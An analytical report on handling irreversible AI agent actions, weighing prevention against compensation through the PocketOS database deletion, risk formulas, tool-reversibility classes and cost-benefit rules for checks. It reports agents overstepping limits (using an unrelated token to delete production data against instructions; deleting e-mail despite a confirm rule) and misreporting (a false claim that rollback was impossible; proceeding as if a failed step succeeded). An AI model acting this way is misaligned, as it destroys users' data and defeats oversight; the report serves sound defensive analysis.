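# Preventing irreversible AI agent actions versus compensating for the losses they cause

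## Two ways to deal with an action that cannot be undone

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on a user's behalf. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state, or that doing so would cost about as much as the loss. For example, an agent may delete the only copy of a database, send money to a stranger or publish a private file. Whoever deploys the agent can use prevention, which means trying to stop a harmful action before it takes effect, or compensation, which means letting the agent run and arranging for somebody to pay whoever bears the loss. Most of the practical difficulty is in deciding how much to rely on each.

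On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach customers. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's programming interface (API) accepted it for every operation, including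 deleting live customer data. A single request removed the database and, as far as PocketOS could see, its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could reach was three months old, so the rental firms lost three months of reservations and the accounts of new customers. When people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. When he published his account, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

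On Sunday Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within thirty minutes, and Cooper confirmed the recovery to ABC News, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The restoration was "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. Retellings based on Crane's first post therefore overstate the permanent loss. For instance, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among its examples of irreversible loss.

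### Where the deletion became final

A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. The model writes a request in a set format, naming a tool and its inputs, and the software around the model executes it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for holding back the effects of agents' actions, describes tool calls as the place where model text becomes a system action. At PocketOS, the decisive call was a short command that sent Railway the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume.

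An agent's trace is the recorded sequence of its tool calls and their results. Xu and colleagues, who also count messages as steps, write it as τ = (a₁, …, a_T), where T is the number of steps. According to Crane, the PocketOS trace contained a failed login, a search that turned up the token, and the deletion request. Only the deletion request destroyed anything, but someone watching would have had a warning earlier, when the agent picked up a credential unrelated to its task.

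The commit point is the moment after which the party that took an action can no longer cancel it alone. Chen and colleagues use a similar definition, in which a side effect commits once it is durable or externally visible and the software running the agent can no longer roll it back automatically. For PocketOS, the commit point came as soon as Railway's API processed the deletion request. If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard, the commit point would have come 48 hours later, because the dashboard scheduled deletions and let customers cancel them during that time. After the incident, Railway (2026) applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which moved the commit point back by two days without changing the operation itself.

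An action can still be reversible after it passes the commit point. PocketOS could not cancel the deletion, but Railway could restore the data from copies that PocketOS had no access to. Reversibility is a matter of degree and often depends on a third party.

A trace can also contain many commit points. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it deleted her e-mail anyway. She had to switch off her computer to stop it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). Interrupting such a run partway through can still save whatever the agent has not yet reached, but this could not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything to one request.

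### Prevention, repair and compensation

Prevention covers any measure that acts before the commit point and lowers the chance or size of the loss. At PocketOS, for example, the agent's written instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent sent the request anyway. Such instructions influence what a model writes but do not block a request once the model has written it, which is why Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing".

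Measures outside the model would have had a better chance. Abdelwahab says that Railway customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the broadest access available. Crane says that tokens could not be limited at all. Even on Abdelwahab's account, the limits restrict where a token works and not which operations it allows, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete that service's data. A confirmation step that the agent could not complete by itself, such as a message to Crane's phone, looks more reliable. So does the 48-hour delay, provided that somebody notices the pending deletion in time, as PocketOS would have, since Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. On where to place such measures, Chen and colleagues point out that an early check can block an effect before it does any damage,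 while a later check can inspect more of the agent's actual behaviour but may come too late to stop the effect.

Repair means restoring the earlier state after the action. It differs from prevention because the action has already taken effect, and from compensation because nobody receives money. PocketOS had two repairs, a partial one from the three-month-old backup and then an apparently complete one by Railway. Neither undid the disruption the rental firms had already suffered that Saturday.

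PocketOS could not have counted on the second repair either. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), had deleted the wrong volume through the same API operation and, in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for any snapshot from before the mistake. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed without a recovery. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps disaster copies regardless of customers' settings, so it is hard to tell whether the data was unrecoverable or nobody looked for it. After the PocketOS recovery became public, a third customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same treatment in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, having lost business records to a command run inside the database. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not commands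 a customer runs within an intact one, although the two losses look much alike to the business that suffers them.

Repair is even harder when the effect lies outside both the deployer's and its host's systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, notes that payments and similar side effects often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own what it has changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any mechanism for rolling an action back.

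In this report, "compensation" means payment to whoever bore a loss, made after the loss has occurred. Software engineers often use the word for a follow-up operation that reverses the side effects of a failed step, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) does. This report calls such an operation "repair."

PocketOS lost working days and some goodwill, and the rental firms did emergency manual work because of a request that none of them had made. Money could have covered much of this even after the data was recovered, but it would not have helped a rental clerk find out on Saturday morning who had booked which car. Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel, but a claim against a software supplier is often difficult because, as Xu and colleagues note, providers tend to disclaim consequential damages, which are indirect losses such as lost business. Whether an insurance policy would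 have paid depends on its wording.

### Expected loss and the worst cases

A deployer comparing these responses usually needs more than one measure of risk. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size. CVaR95 (conditional value at risk) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

Two hypothetical agents each perform a task 100 times. Agent A causes a loss of $500 in each of 20 runs. Agent B causes a loss of $10,000 in only one run.

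- Agent A has an expected loss of 0.20 × $500 = $100 per run. Its five worst runs each cost $500, so its CVaR95 is $500.
- Agent B has an expected loss of 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 per run. Its five worst runs are one loss of $10,000 and four of nothing, so its CVaR95 is $10,000 ÷ 5 = $2,000.

The two agents have the same expected loss. A large company that runs thousands of such tasks might treat them as equal, because the losses average out. They are very different for a business with $5,000 in the bank, since one bad run of agent B would bankrupt it. Deletions like the one at PocketOS resemble agent B's failures, because nothing goes wrong for long stretches and then a loss occurs that is far out of proportion to the task.

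### What each response costs

Now suppose agent B runs 1,000 times and causes ten losses totaling $100,000. Its deployer can add a check that costs $2 per run, catches nine in ten dangerous actions and never blocks harmless work. The check costs $2,000 in total, including $1,980 for the 990 runs that would have done no harm without it. It prevents nine of the ten losses, which reduces expected loss from $100 to $10 per run and CVaR95 from $2,000 to $200.

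The deployer might instead promise to compensate each victim in full. The 990 harmless runs then cost nothing extra and are not delayed. All ten losses still occur, and the deployer pays the victims $100,000. If an insurer covers those payments, the deployer pays a premium whether or not anything goes wrong, which changes who bears the loss but not the total.

Prevention adds a cost to every action it covers, including harmless ones, but it can avert the loss. Compensation pays the victim only after the agent has caused harm, and it shifts the loss to another party rather than eliminating it. With these numbers, the check is clearly worth its cost. On expected loss alone, it would not be if it cost more than $90 per run, which a careful human review easily can.

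Xu and colleagues tested something close to this contrast. In their experiments, more accurate insurance premiums did not change CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, whereas checks that responded to the agent's trace cut it by 72% on 1,000 recorded traces of coding agents. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because closed insurance claims for AI agents do not yet exist and the dollar amounts come from scenarios that the researchers calibrated on public incidents. The finding about premiums is also partly a product of the method, since the traces were already recorded and premiums could not affect what the agents did.

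The prospect of having to pay for harm can lead people to take precautions. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant where a fire would cause $100,000 of harm. A $2,000 sprinkler system would cut the risk of fire from 4% to 1%. Under a negligence rule, the restaurant would have to pay for the harm if it skipped the sprinklers and a fire followed. Its expected liability without them would be 4% × $100,000 = $4,000, more than the sprinklers cost, so it installs them.

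The threat of having to pay then leads the restaurant to take precautions without an inspector. This also costs less to administer than inspecting every restaurant. If checking for sprinklers costs $500 and 1% of restaurants have a fire, a regulator who checks every restaurant in advance spends $500 on each, while a court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant. The saving is only on checking, since the restaurant still has to buy the sprinklers. Similarly, a company that expects to pay for the databases its agent destroys has reason to restrict the agent's tokens and keep backups elsewhere, even if no one inspects its arrangements.

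The argument makes the generous assumptions that every harm leads to a suit, the court makes no mistakes, and the injurer can afford the damages. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), lists inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit among the factors for choosing between liability and safety rules, along with administrative costs and who knows more about the risk. A start-up with few assets, whose agent can erase a much larger customer's records, is what lawyers call judgment-proof. It has too little to lose for the threat of damages to deter it fully. Insurance can also weaken deterrence if a deployer takes less care because someone else will pay (moral hazard).

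Railway's conduct is weak evidence either way. It did not change the API after the loss of 13 April, but it did within days of the loss of 24 April. By then Crane had mentioned lawyers and published a post that would go on to get more than 6.8 million views, so embarrassment explains the change at least as well as liability does.

A deployer generally has to start by establishing which of the agent's possible actions are irreversible, because checking the others brings little benefit. For the irreversible actions, it can compare the cost of a check with the loss the check would prevent, which depends on how many dangerous actions the available reviews, sandboxes and refusals catch. Some will still get through, so the deployer needs to know beforehand who will be liable and whether an insurer or a deposit will cover the loss. If money would not fully compensate the victim, or if the checks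 cost more than the automation earns, the deployer has to ask whether an agent should be doing the task at all.

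## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An agent can do only what its tools and credentials allow, so the sorting starts with a list of tools rather than tasks. The list has to include operations that nobody intends the agent to use. For example, PocketOS's token for web domains also allowed volume deletion.

Many tools need more than one class because their effect depends on their inputs. For example, a tool that runs database queries can count rows or delete a table. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 real tools, giving each the class of its broadest effect and lowering the class only for narrowly defined inputs. Checking that a query begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, is not enough, because such a query can call a function that changes data. An AI system that helped with their ratings classed a browser search tool as read-only because it missed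 an option for naming an output file. Unclassified tools go into the most restrictive class.

### What to ask about each tool

For each line, the deployer asks what happens if the call succeeds exactly as requested, and whether anyone could then restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
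- The party that acted can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may contain every old value, but restoring those values requires separate permission, and customers may still remember a price they have already seen.

The deployer also needs to know how long a restoration would take and what it would cost. A two-day restore is of little use to a shop that takes orders every minute. Some undo operations also expire, such as free cancellation of a booking within 24 hours, and the list should show the deadline next to the tool. *POLAR* (2026), which scores tool calls by reversibility, has a category for actions that are reversible only within some bound, and their score falls to zero when the bound no longer holds.

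The agent is a poor choice for judging or performing the repair. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two incidents that show why. In one, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but carried on as if it had succeeded. It then destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one into the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files where they had never been.

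Tool developers sometimes give partial information about whether a tool's actions can be undone. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, developers can add hints that a tool is read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their own five classes, which run from R0 for reading to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and unrecognised calls. The converted classes differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent act without approval where the draft rating required it.

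The draft ratings are not a reliable answer key either. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Of the other 73, 67 were stricter. The disagreements were over questions such as whether an outsider might see a change and who could reverse it. A deployer therefore does well to record the reason for each rating so that others can challenge it.

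### A scale and a set of classes

Xu and colleagues give each kind of action an irreversibility score, α, between 0 and 1:

| Action | α |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or making a dry run | 0.00 |
| Writing to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Inserting database rows, with rollback available | 0.20 |
| Calling an outside service where repeating the call changes nothing further | 0.25 |
| Calling an outside service where each repeat has a new effect | 0.55 |
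| Writing to a file without version control | 0.60 |
| Running a reversible shell command | 0.65 |
| Deleting something that has a restore path | 0.70 |
| Sending an e-mail or other external message | 0.80 |
| Committing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Running a destructive shell command | 0.95 |
| Deleting or wiping something permanently | 1.00 |

These scores are judgments, and some are hard to defend as judgments of reversibility alone. Deleting a file that can be restored scores 0.70, only slightly less than sending an e-mail that nobody can take back. The ordering seems to reflect how bad such actions tend to be as well as how permanent they are.

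The score feeds into a formula for the risk of a single action:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here β is the number of files, records or people the action affects, which the function σ compresses to a value below 1. γ is uncertainty about the action, δ is its position in the trace, and ε is how clearly one could tell from the logs that the agent caused a loss. The weights w vary by type of work. Because α multiplies everything else, an action with α = 0 has zero risk under this formula, however much data it affects.

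Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that repairs date-handling code and then runs a migration on a live database. The migration has α = 0.90 and its bracketed terms sum to 0.69, so its r is about 0.62. The code edit scores 0.08, and the agent's six reading steps score 0.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, uses classes instead of a number. Typed predicates, which are tests on the structured description of a tool call, decide the class. They cover whether the call moves money and how much, whether it binds a third party, whether it adds to stored data or overwrites it, and whether an overwrite is reversible. The tool's name and the model's own account of what it is doing play no part. An action goes into the first class on this list that fits:

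1. *External commit*: it binds a third party outside the system's control, for example by e-mailing a customer or filing a compliance report.
2. *Monetary high*: it moves more money than a fixed cap allows, as a large refund does.
3. *Monetary low*: it moves money within the cap, as a coupon does.
4. *Destructive*: it overwrites or removes data irreversibly, for example by dropping a database table.
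5. *Modify write*: it overwrites or removes data that can be recovered, for example by updating an address.
6. *Additive write*: it only adds data, such as an internal note.
7. *Read only*: it changes nothing.

Actions in the read-only, additive-write and monetary-low classes run unchanged. For the other classes, Chen's system counts the action against a limited risk budget and, if the budget is too small, substitutes a less powerful action.

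The tests still leave room for judgment. In examples from airline tasks, Chen classifies "book_flight" as monetary high and "book_reservation" as external commit, although the names suggest much the same action.

### Five everyday actions

Suppose an agent works for an online shop that has set the monetary cap at $100. Five of its actions come out as follows.

| Action | α from Xu and colleagues | Class from Chen |
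|---|---|---|
| Looking up a customer's order | 0.00 | Read only |
| Editing a version-controlled file | 0.10 | Modify write |
| Refunding $20 | 0.90 | Monetary low |
| E-mailing a customer | 0.80 | External commit |
| Dropping a database table that has a backup | 0.70 | Destructive |

The schemes disagree most about the $20 refund. The scale treats it as a committed payment, almost as irreversible as an action can be, and the calculation accounts for its small size elsewhere. Chen's rules let it run freely because the shop can afford to lose $20. That is sensible, but it doesn't depend on whether the shop could get the money back. It also stops being sensible if the agent repeats the mistake a thousand times. Chen wants the system to treat one refund split into five as a single exposure, but a thousand $20 refunds to different customers would apparently each pass under the cap and cost $20,000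 in total.

They also rank the e-mail differently. Xu and colleagues rate it as less severe than a payment, whereas Chen rates it as more severe, reasoning that a monetary loss can be priced but no one acting alone can reverse a third party's obligation. Either rating is too severe for a routine delivery notice and about right for a message with another customer's file attached, so severity depends more on the message's content than on the tool that sends it.

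Whether dropping the table can be undone depends on whether the backup counts. The scale lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.70 because the table can be restored. Chen lists dropping a table as destructive and asks whether a change is reversible "within the same boundary", meaning the group of operations that share a risk budget. A backup kept by another team might fail that test. The disagreement about the file edit is milder. Chen's system prices the edit before running it, while the scale treats it as close to harmless.

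The lookup that both schemes treat as safe is harmless by itself, but an agent that has read a private record can later send it somewhere. When Xu and colleagues mapped 10,037 public cyber incidents to types of loss, 93.1% involved exposed private data or secrets. A scheme that rates each call separately can catch such a leak only when the agent sends the data, and that call may look like an ordinary web request.

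Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by raising to R4 any call that could send data out after the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded benchmark runs in which an attacker had succeeded and examined the 29 where they could link the attack to a particular action. Their rule would have stopped that action for approval in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it asked for approval only nine more times than the simple rule. The 11 extra catches all depend on treating web page retrieval as a possible way to leak data, so the result supports that modelling choice more than the classes in general.

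A deployer can use both schemes if it records reversibility and the size of the loss separately. The scale provides starting values for reversibility, which the deployer should then replace with the answers about restoration. A monetary cap is a reasonable way to limit the size of the loss.

### How much irreversibility tells us about risk

Xu and colleagues tested how much each part of their formula contributes by removing one part at a time. With the full formula, the rank correlation between estimated and true risk was 0.948, where 1 would mean it ranked every episode correctly. Without irreversibility, the correlation fell to 0.751. Removing either the number of things affected or the uncertainty lowered it by less than 1%.

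The experiment is weaker evidence that irreversibility matters most than it appears, because its design partly builds in that result. The 5,000 episodes were synthetic. Each began with a hidden true probability of failure, and the simulation set the irreversibility of every action to roughly 0.8 times that probability, plus noise. Risky episodes therefore contained more irreversible actions. The simulation also derived uncertainty from the hidden probability, so the most likely reason removing irreversibility does so much more damage is that the formula multiplies by irreversibility and only adds the other terms.

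A different measure gave the opposite result. When Xu and colleagues removed irreversibility, the error in the estimated insurance price fell by 40.1%. They attribute this drop to fitting a straight line to a nonlinear relationship.

On 5,000 recorded runs of real coding agents, the full score separated failed tasks from successful ones with an AUC of 0.637, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is a weak signal, and a failed coding task doesn't necessarily cause a loss. The main reason to sort actions by irreversibility is therefore to avoid needless checks.

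### Moving an action down the scale

The ratings also depend on how the deployer sets up its systems. Xu and colleagues advise overriding their default scores where backups, transaction logs or approval steps affect whether an action can be undone. For example, putting a folder under version control lowers the score for a write to that folder from 0.60 to 0.10.

Taking a snapshot before each destructive step can make some actions reversible. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system in which a separate program carries out the model's requests. Before this program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, it saves a complete copy, which the user can restore with a command. By default it keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, and the agent cannot alter them. A run that overwrites 150 files would presumably push out the earliest copies before anyone noticed a problem.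 Fokou's general principle also covers database writes, but the working system's list of snapshot triggers does not include them. Copying a large database that changes every second before each step is much harder than copying a file.

Restoring a snapshot can also cause losses. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file exactly to its starting state and erased the second writer's work. A method that merges the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in different paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The same problem occurs in databases, where dropping a table that the agent created by mistake also deletes any rows added since.

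Snapshots may also cover fewer actions than a deployer expects. In the benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, 59 actions added text to a file, but only 15 met their conditions for a private copy that would make the action reversible. Lowering the class of those 15 actions would have removed the request for approval from each, including 14 in runs where the benchmark had injected an attack and a person might have noticed that something was wrong.

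Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a set period, as an e-mail trash folder does. This postpones the commit point to the end of that period, which is 48 hours at Railway. The delay protects the data only if the agent cannot empty the trash itself.

When the system cannot restore the old state, it may be able to run an operation that cancels the effect, which database researchers call a compensating transaction. The idea goes back to *Sagas* (1987), by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) models its classes of agent actions on the same pattern. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs them with compensating operations C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, compensating for the most recent step first.

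For example, an agent that arranges a trip might book a flight, charge a card and then find that the hotel is full. It would compensate by refunding the card and cancelling the flight, which leaves the traveller roughly where they started, perhaps minus a cancellation fee. *POLAR* accounts for such losses by multiplying the score of a compensating operation by (1 − loss weight). If a perfect inverse scores 1 and the loss weight is 0.2, the cancellation scores 0.8. Someone has to write and test the compensating operations before the agent starts, and each can fail like any other step.

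### Where repair stops

No backup can undo a disclosure. A company can delete a message from its own server, but the people who read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let deployers lower the class of many actions by adding backups, but never that of a disclosure. Fokou likewise warns that sent e-mails, published messages and calls to outside services may be impossible to reverse, and recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. A leaked password is a partial exception because the owner can replace it, but the owner can't take back anything an intruder copied before then.

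Repair also fails when somebody has already relied on an agent's mistake. The record may be easy to correct, but the loss comes from what other people did before the correction. Xu and colleagues include the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information about the airline's fare policy. The airline could quickly correct the answer, but the customer had already bought tickets relying on it. The same thing happens when an agent enters a wrong price and a buyer signs a contract, or when it reports a false stock level and a factory orders parts.

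A backup is of little use if the same action can delete both it and the original, as seems to have happened at PocketOS. Vanlightly recommends secure read-only backups, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to delete them. A deployer can check this by trying to delete a test backup with those credentials. The deployer should also restore a copy from time to time to confirm that the data can be recovered.

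### How often agents take irreversible actions

A list of tools shows what an agent could do but not how often it does it. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, 115 of 536 tools (21.5%) are in R4. By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. It found that only 0.8% of them, still about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

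The figure is probably a poor guide to any particular deployment. Anthropic's model Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They saw each call in isolation and could not tell real work from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where long runs of small file edits push the percentage down. Agents in customer service or finance may well send messages and move money much more often.

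A small share of calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If an agent made 100 calls per task and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) would contain at least one irreversible call. Such calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share would be lower on average but close to 100% for an agent whose job is to answer customers.

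The harmless benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed give a rough comparison from other kinds of work. Their rules would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. This overstates the share of irreversible actions because it counts every call in R2 or above, including actions that somebody could reverse except for a small, acceptable difference. The gap between 0.8% and 22% still shows how much the share depends on the kind of work and on which actions count as irreversible. A deployer can get a more useful number by running the agent in a test environment and counting its calls to each tool on the list.

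## Calculating whether a check is worth its cost

A deployer that knows which of its agent's actions are irreversible still has to decide which to check, because checking them all can cost more than the losses it prevents. The usual method is to compare an action's expected cost with and without the check, much as courts do when they decide whether someone was negligent.

Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a loss of size L. A perfect check stops the action whenever it would cause the loss, never blocks harmless work, and costs K each time. Without the check, the deployer expects to lose pL. With it, the deployer spends K. The check is therefore worth its cost when

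pL ≥ K

For example, an action with a 1% chance of losing $10,000 justifies a perfect check that costs up to $100.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general version for a deployer that can allow an action, review it, run it in a sandbox or stop it. The deployer adds the cost of each option to the expected loss that would remain after taking it, then picks the option with the lowest total. Money already spent on the run doesn't affect the choice, because it is the same for every option. *CASEL* (2026) describes a controller for agents on long tasks that makes the same comparison among six options, including asking the user to clarify the request. The controller counts computing and interruptions to the user as separate costs. Stopping the agent also has a cost, since the deployer loses the value of the unfinished task.

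### Missed dangers and wrongly blocked work

Real checks miss some dangerous actions. If a check catches a share d of them, it avoids an expected loss of only dpL. It may also block a share f of harmless actions, each at a cost B in delayed or repeated work. Since a share 1 − p of actions are harmless, the rule becomes

dpL ≥ K + f(1 − p)B

The right-hand side is the full intervention cost. For a cheap automatic check, wrongly blocked work can account for most of it. Suppose a filter costs one cent per action but blocks 5% of harmless actions, and each mistake takes $45 of a support worker's time to fix. The mistakes then cost an average of $2.25 per harmless action, 225 times as much as running the filter.

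When no reviewer is available, the deployer can only allow the action or block it. Blocking is cheaper on average when the probability of harm, p, exceeds B/(B + L), where B is the cost of wrongly blocking an action and L is the loss from a harmful one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also uses this threshold for classifiers in general. If B is $400 and L is $29,200, the deployer should block any action whose probability of harm is above about 1.4%.

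A deployer needs to measure d and f separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error the reviewer makes. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of when a classifier should pass a case to a person, uses a single figure by assuming that the reviewer errs at the same rate on both kinds of case. Under that assumption, if the reviewer is 95% accurate on the same actions, almost all of the errors are false alarms.

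Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as its quality. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives an example in which a robot has failed at something and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%, and a question costs 3 units. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the average cost is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the average cost is 3.0 units if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act. Asking is worthwhile whenever the robot's accuracy is below 59%. That threshold falls to 24% if a question costs 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

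### Allowing for the worst cases

Expected loss treats a common small loss and a rare large one alike. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues add a multiple λ of CVaR95 to the cost of each option. λ is the amount the deployer would pay to lower its CVaR95 by one dollar. A check is then worth its cost when

(fall in expected loss) + λ × (fall in CVaR95) ≥ intervention cost

Agents A and B from the earlier example both have an expected loss of $100 per run, but A loses $500 in 20% of runs and B loses $10,000 in 1%. A check that catches nine in ten dangerous actions lowers expected loss by $90 for either agent, but it lowers CVaR95 by $300 for A and $1,800 for B. With λ = 0.3, the check is worth up to $180 per run for A and $630 for B.

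For a loss of fixed size with a probability below 5%, CVaR95 is 20 times the expected loss. The allowance therefore multiplies the value of a check by 1 + 20λ, which is 7 at λ = 0.3 and 21 at λ = 1, two of the values that Xu and colleagues try. λ depends on how large a loss the deployer could survive, so no measurement can determine it. A firm whose many runs fail independently might set it near zero, while a firm that could go bankrupt from one failure needs a higher value.

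Applying the allowance step by step creates another problem. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that successive CVaR calculations can contradict one another. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of reaching the production system, where it would have a 50% chance of losing $10,000. The deployer could plan to pay $7,000 at that point for a perfect check. At the start of the run, CVaR95 is $1,000 without the check and $1,400 with it, so the deployer plans to skip it. If the agent does reach production, CVaR95 becomes $10,000 without the check and $7,000 with it, so the deployer changes its mind, even though the plan already accounted for this possibility. A deployer comparing expected losses would skip the check both times, which is a reason to use expected loss for individual steps and set a tail limit for the whole run.

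### The DataSync migration

Xu and colleagues work through the rule's inputs for the date-repair agent described earlier, in a task they call DataSync. The agent takes ten actions. It spends the first six searching and reading files. It then edits the date-handling code, runs the tests, migrates the production database, and runs a query to verify the result. The migration overwrites live records, and the agent does not do a dry run first.

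The calculation has four steps:

1. Score each action with the formula given earlier. The migration scores 0.621, the code edit 0.081 and the other eight actions 0.
2. Combine the scores into a session risk R, giving 60% of the weight to the average score and 40% to the worst. The average is 0.070, so R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290.
3. Convert R into a probability of failure with p = σ(6R − 3), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This gives p = 0.221.
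4. Multiply by the $29,200 at stake. The expected loss is 0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453.

The paper assumes that reviewing an action for a coding customer costs $80. A perfect review of this run would therefore prevent losses of about 80 times its cost.

The probability of 0.221 is the estimate after the whole run, but the review has to happen before the migration. The estimate is only 0.059 after the eighth action. It rises to 0.226 once the score includes the migration, then falls to 0.221 because the harmless verification query lowers the average. The software therefore has to score the migration when the agent proposes it, because a warning based only on completed actions would come too late.

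Several numbers in the example are given to more digits than their accuracy justifies. At R = 0, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.047, even for an agent that has only read files. Multiplied by $29,200, that is an expected loss of almost $1,400 from actions that the same method treats as unable to cause a loss. Reviewing the migration can remove only the risk that the migration adds, so the rise in failure probability from 0.059 to 0.226, worth about $4,900, is a better estimate of the review's value.

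The 40% term also doesn't match its definition. Xu and colleagues define it as the average of the worst 20% of action scores, which for ten actions means the worst two, but they use only the worst one. Averaging the scores for the migration and the code edit lowers the failure probability to about 0.13 and the expected loss to about $3,800.

The reported CVaR95 (the average loss in the worst 5% of runs) of about $18,327, which is used to calculate the run's insurance premium, is too low given the paper's own inputs. If 22% of such runs fail at an average cost of $29,200, the worst 5% are all failures and must cost at least $29,200 on average.

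None of these corrections brings the expected loss close to $80. They matter more for a second test in the example, which triggers an alert when p exceeds 0.15 and the current action's irreversibility exceeds 0.5. The migration would not trigger this alert if the worst two scores were averaged as defined. The 15% threshold is also hard to reconcile with the economic rule. For a loss of $29,200, it lets actions with expected losses of up to $4,380 run unchecked, which makes sense only if a perfect check costs that much.

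### The break-even probability

The rule also gives the probability of loss at which a check breaks even, which is K/(dL) if wrongly blocked work is ignored. The table below shows this probability for an $80 review with $29,200 at stake. The other columns use the DataSync estimate of p = 0.221.

| Share of dangerous actions caught | Break-even probability | Expected loss avoided | Expected loss remaining |
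|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27% | $6,453 | $0 |
| 72% | 0.38% | $4,646 | $1,807 |
| 13.6% | 2.0% | $878 | $5,575 |

The 72% is the share of a preventable loss that Xu and colleagues assume a control removes. The 13.6% is a measured catch rate, and the next section describes its source. Combining it with the $80 review is only illustrative, because the cost and the catch rate come from different settings. A reviewer who spends $80 worth of time on one migration may well catch more than someone who glances at a stream of approval requests.

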